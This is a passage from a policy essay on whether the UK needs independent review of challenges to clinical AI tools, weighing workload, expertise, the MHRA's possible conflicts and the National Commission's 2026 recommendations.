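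Several organisations can overlap and still leave a gap. Watkins could complain to two regulators, but neither gave him a timely public answer. Duplication is a good objection to creating a new organisation, but it doesn't count much against independent review, because a government could fill the gap by giving an existing body a duty to answer by a deadline.

Expertise is also scarce. A reviewer of the liver score has to understand both survival statistics and liver disease, and the UK has only seven adult liver transplant centres. Most of the obvious experts work at one of these centres and have patients who would gain or lose from the review's outcome. The body could keep a part-time panel, as California does for medical reviews, and use specialists from abroad when every UK specialist has a conflict of interest. It would still compete for statisticians with hospitals, the MHRA and companies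 that pay more.

Complaints could overwhelm an independent review body. If 200 hospitals each used ten tools and had one serious dispute per tool every year, the body would have 2,000 disputes to review. At 100 hours per review, it would need about 120 full-time reviewers. If hospitals first had to answer the clinician in writing within 14 days, and that settled nine disputes in ten, about 12 reviewers would be enough. The body should be able to act without waiting for the hospital's answer when patients are in immediate danger. It also shouldn't require several reports about the same tool before it acts, because a fault that raises a tool's miss rate from 8 to 12 per cent might never produce more than one report.

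Developers worry about delay. techUK's *Safe, Fast and Trusted* says that two-thirds of industry respondents to the call for evidence thought the current framework restricts innovation. Companies have an interest in saying so, but delaying a good tool can also harm patients. A body that considers challenges after a tool is in use wouldn't delay its launch, though the risk of suspension might make some hospitals slower to buy it. Independent review could also encourage hospitals to use AI. ai@cam's *Reflections on the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026), a commentary from Cambridge, argues that much of the innovation people hope for can't happen without trustworthy institutions. That is plausible, but nobody seems to have measured whether independent review would increase or reduce the use of AI in hospitals.

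The most practical alternative is to strengthen the MHRA. It already receives device reports, and a new body would take years to build the same knowledge. Parliament could require the MHRA to answer clinicians' challenges within a fixed time and to collect performance data from every hospital that uses an AI tool.

The MHRA may have its own interest in the outcome of a review. A health bill before Parliament would allow a new licensing regime for medical devices, including AI. Under it, the MHRA could assess and license devices itself instead of relying on outside approval companies, according to Arnold & Porter's *Virtual And Digital Health Digest* (2026). A clinician who then reported that a licensed tool was faulty would be asking the MHRA to find fault with its own decision. The government also wants speed. The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare's *Summary minutes*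 from December 2025 record an ambition for Great Britain to be the "fastest and safest place" to regulate AI and medical software. Speed and safety will sometimes conflict, and a regulator under pressure to approve tools quickly isn't the ideal judge of whether it should have taken longer over one.

A small panel, rather than a new agency, could review how the MHRA handles challenges to clinical AI. The MHRA would investigate each challenge first, and the panel would hear only those where a clinician or patient had good grounds to dispute the MHRA's answer, or had received no answer in time. The panel would need its own budget and the right to see everything the MHRA had seen. Nobody has tested such a panel for clinical AI, but it would cost much less than a second regulator and could close if few people used it.

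### What the UK has chosen

The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare (2026) could have proposed a new body, because its remit covered accountability and clinical practice as well as devices. It seems to have preferred to strengthen the existing ones. Neither the MHRA's announcement of the 44 recommendations nor the law firms' summaries mention an independent body to hear challenges.

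Several recommendations would nevertheless make faulty AI easier to challenge. New AI models would start with a staged authorisation, which the Commission compares to a learner driver's L-plates, and would gain fuller approval by performing well under close supervision. AI devices would then be monitored continuously while in use. Members of the public could search for safety information about a particular device, including adverse incidents. If they could have done so in 2017, Watkins could have checked whether anyone else had reported the same fault. Eastern Eye's *Can rules built for stethoscopes and plasters keep up* adds that the MHRA could withdraw approval from a product that stopped working effectively.

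Mondaq describes another recommendation, that contracts should state which risk controls the manufacturer is responsible for and which the healthcare provider must handle. The Commission hopes this will prevent frontline staff from carrying all the responsibility after a tool goes live. A contract could also require the developer to give logs to an outside reviewer, which would let a hospital group arrange independent review without waiting for a new law. Clinicians can't enforce a contract they aren't party to, so they would still depend on their managers to use it.

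The Commission is less definite about patients who come to harm. It recommends that the Department of Health and Social Care bring together healthcare organisations from across the UK to ensure that patients can get redress when their care falls below a reasonable standard. Henrietta Hughes, the Commission's deputy chair and England's Patient Safety Commissioner, said that patients wanted clear accountability if things go wrong and that the recommendations deliver "exactly" that. This seems premature, because injured patients still wouldn't know from this recommendation whom to complain to or what that person could do.

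HSSIB's interim chief executive, Rosie Benneyworth, said in *Our response to the National Commission's recommendations on safe adoption of AI* (2026) that patients and professionals must have "easy routes to raise concerns" and be able to influence how AI is governed. She didn't call for a new body, and said that managing AI's safety isn't the responsibility of any one organisation. Shared responsibility is sensible when each organisation knows its part, but it also gives each of them a reason to wait for another to act.

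The MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations on the Regulation of AI* (2026) accepted every recommendation in October. A working group that includes the MHRA, the Care Quality Commission, professional regulators and NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the NHS, will try to clarify who is responsible for what. A programme board will meet quarterly to oversee the reforms, and a detailed plan with roles and deadlines is due by spring 2027. The working group would be the natural group to decide who must answer a clinician whose hospital has rejected her challenge.

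The MHRA could also test whether independent review helps through AI Airlock, its programme for testing new approaches to regulation with real products. The Health Research Authority's *Government response to AI in healthcare recommendations published* (2026) says that applications have opened for the programme's third phase, which will focus on monitoring devices after launch and managing them safely. The MHRA could include a few disputed tools, let an outside panel examine their logs, and record how long each review took and whether the panel found anything the hospital and developer had missed.
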